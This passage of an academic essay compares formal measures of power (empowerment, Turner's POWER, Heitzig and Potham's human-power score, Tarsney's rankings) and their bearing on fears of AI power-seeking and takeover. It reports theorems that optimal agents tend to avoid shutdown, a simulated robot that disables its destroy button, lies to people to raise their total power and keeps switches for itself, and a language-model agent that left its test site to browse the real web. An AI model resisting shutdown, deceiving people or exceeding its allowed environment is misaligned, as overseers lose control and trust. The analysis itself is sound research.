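Whoever applies the formula must choose how long after the action to look at the state. In an early test that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent in a maze can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach in a given number of steps. Suppose one agent is in the middle of a closed room, three squares by three, and another is halfway along a very long corridor one square wide. After one step, the first can reach five squares and the second three. After four steps, both can reach nine. After ten steps, the agent in the corridor can reach 21 squares, which gives it 4.4 bits of empowerment, while the agent in the room can still reach only nine, which gives it 3.2 bits.

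The mayor's lead over the envoy also disappears if one waits until the paint has worn off.

Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. An agent that can react to what it sees along the way may have more empowerment, and Salge and colleagues call this the closed-loop version. It seems closer to Christiano's flexible influence, which is valuable because it lets the agent decide later.

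The amount of noise depends partly on what the agent knows. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of a perfect switch on a random half of all days. A signalman who knows today's wiring has 1 bit of control, and one who doesn't has 0. Goldman's man at the locked safe is in a similar position. If the analyst calculates the man's control using the safe's real combination, opening the safe is one of the results he can produce. If the analyst instead averages over every combination the man thinks possible, the man has almost no control.

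Other people can also be a source of noise. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent it cannot predict accurately, so an agent that maximises its empowerment avoids the other. By this measure, an envoy could gain power over a negotiation just by understanding the other side better, which seems right.

### Which results count as different

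The hardest choice is which states to count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in each hand matters too. They count only the differences that the agent itself can perceive. Moving your hand also makes particular neurons fire, but this does not add to your empowerment if you never perceive it, directly or indirectly.

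This makes the grouping of states depend on the agent's senses. A mayor who cannot tell green from yellow has three distinguishable results and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. But an envoy who decides whether war breaks out and never learns the result has no empowerment. The rule suits an animal that must respond to its surroundings, but it is a poor measure of influence over the long-term future, because nobody alive today will perceive most of the results. It also counts some trivial control. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that an animal living in the dark would gain empowerment from the ability to make a flash it can see, even if the flash were useless to it.

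Later researchers often choose the relevant states themselves. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies, which is a reason not to include everything.

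In one constructed example, a robot decides which of two control panels will respond to a person who has one of four possible goals. On the first panel, she can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but she can't reach any of the goals because the switches don't affect them. The second panel lets her reach whichever goal she has. It allows only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or reach none. A robot that maximises her empowerment will give her the useless switches. Adding more switches to the first panel widens the gap in bits without limit.

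Measuring how much the results reveal about the person's goal does not fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, a person with two possible goals gets what she wants 90% of the time, and an observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal can only bring about the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants.

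Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person could reliably reach any one of N mutually exclusive goals, her empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits. Someone with less than 2 bits therefore cannot fully control which of four such goals comes about. The converse fails, because someone with 9 bits may have no control over any of them. This makes empowerment more useful for showing that people lack power than for showing that they have it.

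### Whether the evaluator comes back in

Choosing which states to count as different looks very much like an evaluator's job. If only peace and war count, the mayor has 0 bits and the envoy has 1. If the four paint colours count as well, the mayor has 2 bits and the envoy still has 1. Describing the war in more detail does not raise the envoy's total, because two actions, each with a guaranteed result, can lead to only two results. Ranking the envoy higher requires treating some of the colours as the same.

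The best reply is that listing different results requires far less than specifying a utility function. An envoy who wants peace and a general who wants war can agree that peace and war are different results, and use the same list to measure everyone's empowerment without favouring either's goals. Some comparisons don't depend on the list. A deputy mayor who may use only white or yellow paint can never have more empowerment than the mayor, however anyone groups the colours.

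The reply shows that empowerment can be neutral about which results are good, but not that it is neutral about which differences count. Two people who agree on the list may still disagree about how much each difference matters, and the formula in effect weights them all equally. A mother whose son is of military age could accept every fact in the calculation and still reject the conclusion that the mayor has twice the envoy's power. So the measure still needs an evaluator, though one with a smaller job than assigning a utility to every outcome.

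### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Engineers have tried empowerment as a goal for AI assistants because an assistant that gives people more control may not have to guess what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) first tested this in *AvE* on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides. A robot could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When the robot tried to infer the goal from two candidates that included the right one, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. When the candidates left out the right goal, the success rate fell to 55%, because the robot sometimes put a block on it. When the robot instead maximised the person's empowerment, the person always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps on average.

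Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game, with an AI copilot that could override their controls but could not see the landing site. They rewarded one copilot only for how the game went. The other also received a bonus for keeping the craft where random commands would send it to widely varying places, a rough substitute for empowerment that is quicker to compute. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented landing, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one cannot. An assistant rewarded too heavily for preserving people's options may therefore prevent people from using them.

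Later studies mostly use "effective empowerment", which measures the information that a person's actual choices carry about later states, rather than the maximum they could carry. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to raise it in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate, but it brings back the exercise fallacy. A king who could dismiss his ministers but predictably never does has no effective empowerment in that respect.

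*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. Routine code is easy to predict, so a programmer's choices in typing it carry little information. The researchers used a language model, a system that predicts text, to find the longest predictable continuation from a given point in existing programs. They trained the assistant to write that much and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

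In a test with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. They may have preferred it partly because its suggestions were about half as long, but brevity is probably not the whole explanation. In tests where another AI model played the programmer, the assistant led to more correct programs than one that stopped after ten tokens. The method only approximates empowerment, because it treats any unpredictable text as an important choice, including typing errors.

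### Measuring the empowerment of AI agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the effective empowerment of AI agents that act by reading and writing text. The method needs to count "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same state, so it uses a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar numerical codes. Which results count as different therefore depends partly on how the network encodes them.

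On a customer-service test about airlines, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and so did task success. On a similar test about shops, where all the models did very badly, the smaller ones had higher estimated empowerment because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. One model had high estimated empowerment on tasks involving a copy of Reddit but did poorly at the tasks themselves. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test site and browsed the real web. The error messages and extra websites were different states, but the people running the tests did not care about those differences.

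The measure worked better at detecting an important step. In a version of the test where agents had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page, entering valid login details averaged 0.27 bits and entering invalid ones averaged −0.09. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in the score to notice when an agent gains access to something it should not have, without anyone having to list every case beforehand.

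Raising one person's empowerment can lower someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a small grid with boxes in the way. They trained four versions of the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and tested each on 100 random layouts. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the version, the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. Assistants that instead tried to infer and serve the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest rate came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place.

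Some of these losses appear only in comparison with an assistant that acts at random. In one layout the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant did not move the box. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with having no assistant at all, the bystander lost nothing. In other layouts the assistant did harm the bystander, for example by occupying the square the bystander was trying to reach.

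Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Both people's empowerment is measured in bits, a common unit that their utilities lack. Adding the two amounts with equal weight still assumes that a bit of control is worth the same to both people, even if one needs it to get out of a corner and the other only to choose between two equally good routes.

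## Averaging an agent's success over many possible goals

Someone can have 9 bits of empowerment and still get nothing she wants, because the formula doesn't include her goals. One remedy is to define power using so many different goals that no particular agent's goals determine the result. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this informally in 2021. He defined power as, roughly, whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", and Bales adopts this definition. Money is the usual example, since a hospital, a drug cartel and a machine whose goal is paperclips can all use it. The key to an allotment shed would hardly count as power on this definition, because it helps almost no one except the gardener.

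Carlsmith's definition doesn't specify how wide the variety must be or how to compare something that helps nearly all agents a little with something that helps half of them a great deal. Averaging over goals settles both points once someone has decided which goals to include and how much each counts.

### Turner's POWER

The best-known average of this kind is Alexander Turner's POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it for Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent acting step by step. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that action and the current state. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent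 collects whenever it is in that state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

The definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the present state, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from s onwards under the reward function R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The weights on future steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. POWER therefore lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

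Suppose the analyst draws each state's reward independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. These models usually represent a switched-off machine as a state the agent can never leave, so its POWER is that state's average reward, 1/2. An agent that can go to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, which gives it a POWER of 2/3. If it can stay in one of the two but visit the other only every second step, its POWER is lower, approaching 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

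### The mayor and the envoy under POWER

We can compare the mayor and the envoy by treating each office as a state and assuming that its holder's choice lasts for ever. On average, k independent draws divide the range from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, so the highest draw averages k/(k + 1). The mayor, with four colours, scores 4/5, and the envoy, with peace and war, scores 2/3. The mayor is ahead, as with counting and with bits, but each extra option adds less than the one before, and a fifth colour would add only 1/30.

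Now suppose nobody's goals distinguish between the colours, so white, yellow, green and blue always share one reward. The mayor gets that reward whatever he does, so his score falls to 1/2, while the envoy still scores 2/3. Their order has reversed, although both officials have the same actions and results as before.

Mixtures of the two cases fall in between. If a share q of goals are indifferent between the colours and the rest give each colour an independent reward, the mayor scores

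q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 4/5,

which equals the envoy's 2/3 when q is 4/9. The envoy has more POWER if any larger share of goals ignores the colour of the town hall. The size of the rewards matters too. If every goal ranks the colours but their rewards always fall between 0.45 and 0.55, the mayor scores only 0.53.

So values enter through the distribution over goals. Even drawing every reward independently involves a value judgment, because it assumes that paint matters as often and as much as war. POWER handles similar options better than empowerment does, because the analyst can give ivory and cream paint rewards that are nearly always close, rather than having to declare the two colors the same or different. The analyst must still decide how close those rewards should be.

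### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the choice of reward distribution. If the only state with any reward is the one in which the machine is off, being off has the highest possible POWER. Their theorems therefore compare states across families of distributions. Each family contains a distribution and every variant made by reassigning its rewards among the states. A comparison holds for "most" distributions if, in every family, at least as many members favour it as oppose it.

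Their first main result is that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions. The options include a copy if swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do from the second state into part of what it could do from the first. In the example, swapping peace with white and war with yellow turns the envoy's options into half of the mayor's. The same swap turns any distribution that favours the envoy into one that favours the mayor, so the distributions that favour the envoy can never outnumber those that favour the mayor.

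The distribution in which all four colours share a reward belongs to one of these families. In every member, four of the six results share a reward and the other two have independent rewards of their own. There are 15 ways to choose those two:

| The two results with their own rewards | Number of ways | Mayor | Envoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 6 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| One colour, and peace or war | 8 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
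| Peace and war | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The theorem holds because six members favour the mayor and only one favours the envoy, but that one is by far the closest to what people care about.

Turner and colleagues use the same technique to predict behaviour. They prove that, under similar conditions, keeping options open is best for most reward functions. For most reward functions, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will also avoid ending up in any given state for ever. If being switched off is a state it can't leave, the agent will tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch ends the game, staying alive is best for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

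The proofs assume that the world is finite, and that the agent can observe all of it and always takes the best action. They also require one part of the world to contain a copy of another, which irregular random events can prevent. The best action doesn't always lead to more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the second move is better for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the first is a detour for them.

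The assumption of perfect choice also gives some odd results about what people can do. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, so POWER treats the reader as able to win the lottery, much as a purely physical account treats Goldman's man as able to open the safe. To fix this, Turner and colleagues replace the best policy that exists with the best one the agent knows, so an agent can gain power by learning. They imagine a machine with an astronomical number of buttons and five possible end states, two of which can each be reached by only one particular button. With independent uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and presses at random scores 1/2. Once it has found the three easy end states it scores 3/4, and if it learned the whole machine it would score 5/6.

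### Thorstad's objections

Many people have taken these theorems as support for the fear that AI systems will seize power from humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they offer little support for it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. The fear of AI takeover requires the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power is useful.

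Thorstad first objects that the theorems don't explain why a machine would try to take over. They concern resistance to being switched off, which helps to explain why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve whatever goal it has, which might be to save the whales. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans could itself close off options.

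Turner and colleagues have largely conceded this. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. They also say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

In a second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine does things like counting sheep. The machine can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the machine could do elsewhere, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or a sensible machine would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case counting states was never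 a good guide to what the machine would do.

One could reply that Dreamland has to be enormous, because outnumbering the states of the physical world is much harder than outnumbering those of two small rooms. This answers the engineering proposal but does not resolve the other half of the dilemma. With independent rewards, a machine that can choose among 1,000 sheep for ever has a POWER of 1,000/1,001, far more than the mayor or the envoy. The sheep raise the same problem as the four colours of paint, and it affects POWER as a measure as well as the predictions.

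The third objection is that reassigning an agent's rewards shows little about how the agent will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this does not show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to reassign his values so that they favour a crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one.

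Turner and colleagues partly answer this in the 2019 paper, noting that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that designers may still struggle to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The difficulty depends on how training shapes a machine's goals, which their model does not include. Thorstad is hopeful, partly because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right reasons. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could identify the right answer, but weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

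Thorstad seems right that counting reassignments cannot show how likely machines are to seek power. But most of his case is about what agents will do. A machine that could take over the world but only wants to save whales still has the power to take over. Denying this would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Turner's measure was meant for studying what machines might do to people, whereas the one in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) was designed for machines to use on people's behalf. Their AI system's only goal is to raise a combined score for human power. It does so "softly", usually but not always taking the action with the highest score. They hope this will limit the damage if the score leaves out something important.

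They define a goal as a set of states. The goal of having a white town hall, for example, is the set of all states in which the town hall is white. A person either reaches a goal or does not, so her success at goal g is the probability V(g), between 0 and 1, that she reaches it. This avoids comparing different people's utilities and prevents a "utility monster", someone with enormous utilities, from outweighing everybody else.

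To calculate V(g), the robot needs a model of how the person would act if g were her goal. In the model, she acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning. She expects other people to follow social norms, and she expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't committed to avoiding. This last assumption is deliberately unrealistic, to give the robot a reason to make commitments. For example, she can do little with a row of unlabelled buttons, but if the robot labels them and commits to obeying, she can get what she wants. The robot then calculates her real chance of success from her predicted behaviour, its own plans and its best estimate of what others will do.

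The person's power in bits is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so the mayor has 2 and the envoy 1, as with empowerment. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. The railway signalman whose switch sends one train in ten the wrong way has a 0.9 chance with either goal, which gives log₂ (2 × 0.81) ≈ 0.70 bits.

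Suppose someone must choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes in all. She can reach each prize with probability 1/2, so her power is log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Someone with no choice and one certain result also has 0 bits. Someone who faces a single coin toss and cannot influence it has −1 bit. The measure therefore mixes control with certainty, and a person's measured power can rise merely because the world becomes more predictable.

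To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham first turn each person's bits back into an effective number of goals, X = 2^W. The robot's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η,

where the sum runs over everyone and η is slightly more than 1. Going from one goal to two raises a person's contribution by 1/2, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by about 0.0001, so the robot gains most by helping those who have least. The robot then adds up its expected rewards over time, with later ones discounted. Making η larger than 1 discourages it from giving people a great deal of power at one time and very little at another.

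None of these steps uses what anyone actually wants. Heitzig and Potham leave preferences out because they change, observers cannot reliably work them out from behaviour, and a robot that acted on a mistaken guess could do great harm. A robot that allows for many goals should also keep accepting new instructions, because the person may have changed her mind. The main alternative Heitzig and Potham have in mind is the "assistance game", in which a machine starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it by watching her.

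### What the robot does

The only simulation placed a robot and a person on a small grid, with a locked door between the person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was, and treated every open square as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times from different random starting points. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way.

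This shows that the method can produce useful help without guessing the person's goal. But a robot that maximised her empowerment would probably have opened the door too, since an open door lets her reach more squares. The simulation also had only one person on the grid, so it could not test how the robot trades one person's power against another's.

In small examples that Heitzig and Potham solved by hand, the robot limits how many options it offers, because too many can overwhelm a person who reasons imperfectly. A robot maximising the person's empowerment would offer as many as it could. If the person gives the wrong order one time in ten, Heitzig and Potham's robot asks her to confirm twice before it acts. Their revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also counts the delay from the first round of questions, and the robot then asks only once.

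A less comfortable result is that the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the one that would destroy it, because losing the robot may permanently reduce a person's power. In one case from the 2025 paper, a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance at each step of pressing any button that works. The robot disables the destroy button no matter how many goals she could reach alone. If the chance that she will press that button is only 0.1%, the robot leaves it working only if she could still reach about 92 goals without help.

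The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people must each choose whether to cooperate. If only one does, the other is certain to reach his goal and the cooperator has a 1/3 chance. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance, and if neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The robot gets its highest score by falsely convincing each of them that the other will refuse, so that both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham say the gain in total power might justify the lie.

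Finally, the score includes only human power, so nothing in it directly stops the robot from gaining more for itself. In another example, the robot opens a series of boxes full of switches. It gives people the switches whose labels they can read and keeps the larger number that only it can understand, so everyone's power grows but the robot's grows fastest.

### Value judgements in the goals and in the sum

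The 2026 paper derives similar formulas from explicit axioms, which makes the value judgements easier to find. One axiom is that a person's power must depend only on how well she can reach goals, not on which goals they are, so the mayor still scores higher than the envoy. Another requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. The ability to start a war therefore adds as much to the envoy's power as the ability to prevent one. Counting them equally is reasonable in a description of what the envoy can do, but odd in a score that a machine is supposed to raise. Heitzig and Potham rely on the combined score to deal with such cases, because the victims' loss of power would count against the war.

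The choice of goals matters even on the small grid, where every possible goal was a place for the person to stand. If she had wanted the door kept locked, perhaps because there was a dog behind it, the robot would have raised her score by unlocking it against her wishes.

Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, and update the weights as it learns. If each colour had a tenth of the weight of peace or war, the mayor's sum would be 0.4 and the envoy's 2, so the envoy would rank higher. With enough learning, the robot would become an ordinary assistant that serves the goals it believes people have. The weights would then be estimates of what people want, subject to the errors that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid by leaving preferences out.

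Combining people's scores involves further judgements. With the 2025 formula, if two people have two options each, no gain to one of them can make up for reducing the other to a single option. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to a minimal individual right. It weakens quickly as the population grows. If three people have two options each, the robot may reduce one person to a single option to give the other two five each, because 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 is less than 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2. With a thousand others, raising each of them from 2 effective options to a little over 2.002 is enough to outweigh that person's loss.

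The 2026 paper's formula raises each 1/X to the power ξ, and a larger ξ strengthens the protection. To protect one person's last choice against gains to k others who each start with two options, 2^ξ must be at least k + 1. For eight billion others, ξ must be about 33, and the people with the least power then determine almost the whole score. Facts about what people can do don't determine which value between 1 and 33 is right.

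The combined score also treats humanity as a collection of individuals. Heitzig and Potham note that one could instead measure what groups can achieve together, which would matter for problems like an arms race that no nation can end alone. Their formula works only for a fixed list of people. Because each person adds a positive amount to the sum of 1/X, every birth lowers the score, however much power the child will have. If the robot stopped counting people when they died, each death would raise the score.

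## Why some positions cannot be ranked by power without knowing goals

Turner's POWER and Heitzig and Potham's score can compare any two positions, but only after someone has chosen a set of goals and weighted them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney tries to rank positions while assuming almost nothing about goals, so that the ranking can help predict what agents will choose. Many people who fear an AI takeover believe that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power. If they are right, we should be able to say that an agent will probably choose the position with more power, even if we know nothing about its goals.

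### Random agents

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome. The number of outcomes is finite and at least three. A position is a point in the tree together with everything that could still follow. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, so each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes. The agent's menu at a position is the set of lotteries it could get from there.

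Suppose the possible outcomes are a, b and c, and a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a choice. If it lands heads, the outcome is a. If it lands tails, the agent picks any of the three. The agent can therefore get a for certain, an even chance of a or b, or an even chance of a or c. It can also get any mixture of these lotteries by randomizing its pick. Every lottery over three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent getting one outcome for certain. A menu, the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, is then a region of that triangle.

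The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Since nobody knows what they are, Tarsney treats them as random and places three conditions on their probability distribution:

- It is symmetric, which means that giving the same utilities to different outcomes never changes how likely they are.
- It is regular, which means that every region of possible utility functions with some volume has some probability.
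- It is almost surely non-uniform, which means that the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all the outcomes.

A "random agent" has utilities drawn from some distribution of this kind and chooses at random between tied options. Tarsney's results have to hold for every such distribution. He does not assume, as the earlier calculations of POWER did, that the utilities are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

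### Larger menus

Tarsney's simplest ranking is by inclusion, where one position gives strictly more power than another if its menu contains everything on the other's menu and something else. The mayor with four colours of paint therefore outranks a deputy who may use only white or yellow. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, points out that one menu includes another exactly when it is at least as good for every possible utility function.

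An agent whose utility function is drawn at random is more likely than not to choose the higher-ranked position. That position offers the larger menu, which can never be worse, so the agent chooses the smaller one only if the two tie. To show that they don't always tie, Tarsney takes a lottery that appears only on the larger menu. Some utility function rates it above everything on the smaller menu, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions, which together have positive probability because the distribution is regular. In the colour example, if no two colours have the same utility, the agent's favourite is green or blue half the time, and it then prefers the mayor's office. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks at random, so it chooses the mayor's office three times in four overall.

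Interiority is more demanding. It requires the larger menu to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Compare an agent who must accept equal chances of a, b and c with an agent who can raise any one of them to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. Call this ability the boost. It increases expected utility by

2/5 × (utility of the best outcome − average utility),

which is positive unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes.

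Tarsney proves that when one position's menu lies in the interior of another's, a random agent chooses the higher-ranked position, the one with the larger menu, with probability 1. The agent can take the best lottery on the smaller menu and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger menu. The mayor does not outrank the deputy in this sense, because someone whose favourite colour is white would do equally well in either office.

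### Whether the value of power is a tautology

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions make it a tautology that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, having more of it helps by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect them.

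The definition Gallow criticises depends on the agent's actual ends, while inclusion and interiority don't. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but he gives two reasons to think they matter. One is that they show when agents will take risks for power. If a position is better in the sense of interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk to reach it. In the example above, any such agent with equal chances of a, b and c would accept a gamble between the boost and its worst outcome, as long as the chance of losing the gamble was below 1/6. An agent that likes only one of the three outcomes would accept any chance of losing below 4/9.

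Tarsney's other reason is that the two rankings cover several things that writers on AI expect agents to seek. A destroyed agent has one lottery left. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival ranks at least as high by inclusion. Free information never shrinks a menu, because the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power may extend the menu in every direction if it helps with every goal, though Tarsney acknowledges that this is quite an idealisation.

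This answers the charge of tautology, but Gallow also worries about the drawbacks of gaining and having power. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. Even having more options can lead to longer deliberation and resentment from other people. In Tarsney's model, these drawbacks would change the outcomes, so one menu would no longer include the other.

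Most real choices seem to involve positions that cannot be ranked by power without knowing the chooser's goals. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) observe that being President of the United States helps with a great many goals but gets in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. They think nearly everyone would accept an easy ten million dollars, but many people would avoid becoming president. Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority.

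### Swapping outcomes

Tarsney's "permuted inclusion" ranks more positions by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. One position has strictly more power than another if some relabelling would make its menu strictly include the other's. The mayor therefore ranks above the envoy, because swapping two of the colours with peace and war, as in Turner's theorem, makes the mayor's menu strictly include the envoy's. If a random agent ranks the six results without ties, it would rather be mayor whenever its favourite is a colour, which happens two-thirds of the time.

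Permuted inclusion doesn't always make the higher-ranked position more likely, however. Tarsney compares a fixed lottery with a choice between two others:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Choice, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Choice, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping a and b turns the fixed lottery into the first option of the position with a choice, so that position ranks higher. But every agent that prefers a to b takes the fixed lottery, and every agent that prefers b to a takes the position with a choice. The extra option benefits only agents that would have chosen that position anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either position.

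Permuted interiority avoids this problem by requiring the relabelled menu to lie in the interior of the other. In the earlier coin toss, heads brings a and tails lets the agent pick. The alternative here is a fixed lottery that gives b with probability 3/5 and a and c with probability 1/5 each. Swapping a and b moves this lottery into the interior of the coin-toss menu. Everyone who prefers a to b chooses the coin toss, and so do some agents who slightly prefer b, because choosing after tails is worth more to them than the extra chance of b. If the utilities of the three outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent prefers the coin toss with probability 25/36. An agent that wants only b prefers the fixed lottery, which gives it a 3/5 chance of b instead of 1/2.

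Tarsney states his results about permuted rankings for any relabelling of outcomes, but they hold in general only for relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs. Let lottery X give outcomes a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and let lottery Y give them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Moving each probability along one place turns X into Y, so the two are equal under permuted inclusion, and Tarsney's proof implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. But suppose each agent wants just one outcome, and a, b and c are equally common favourites. Agents who want a choose X, while those who want b or c choose Y, so two-thirds of agents choose Y. Giving a few agents other goals makes the distribution regular and barely changes this result. Permuted interiority fails in the same way if X's menu is made very slightly larger. Turner and colleagues' theorems avoid the problem because they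 use only pairwise swaps.

The permuted rankings also rely on symmetry, unlike inclusion and interiority, so Thorstad's objection to reassigning an agent's values applies to these rankings as well as to Turner's theorems. If hardly anyone cares about the colour of the town hall, the distribution of goals is not symmetric, and we cannot predict anything from the mayor's higher rank.

### A pair that no ranking can order

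All four rankings leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition can rank every pair and still predict what random agents choose. The proof for three outcomes needs only two positions, a boost and a veto. The boost lets an agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. The veto lets an agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely.

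Suppose an agent dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others, so its utilities are 1, 1 and 0. With the veto it removes the bad outcome and gets 1. With the boost it gets at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses the veto. Now suppose an agent likes only one outcome, so its utilities are 1, 0 and 0. The veto gives it 1/2 and the boost gives it 3/5, so it chooses the boost.

Tarsney calls agents "easy to please" if they find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if they find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible. Easy-to-please agents want protection from the few outcomes they dislike, while hard-to-please agents want to make the few they like more probable. This difference can grow with the number of outcomes. In Tarsney's general version with 100 outcomes, the veto gives a hard-to-please agent a 1/99 chance of getting its favourite outcome, while the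 boost gives it a 3/102 chance, nearly three times as high.

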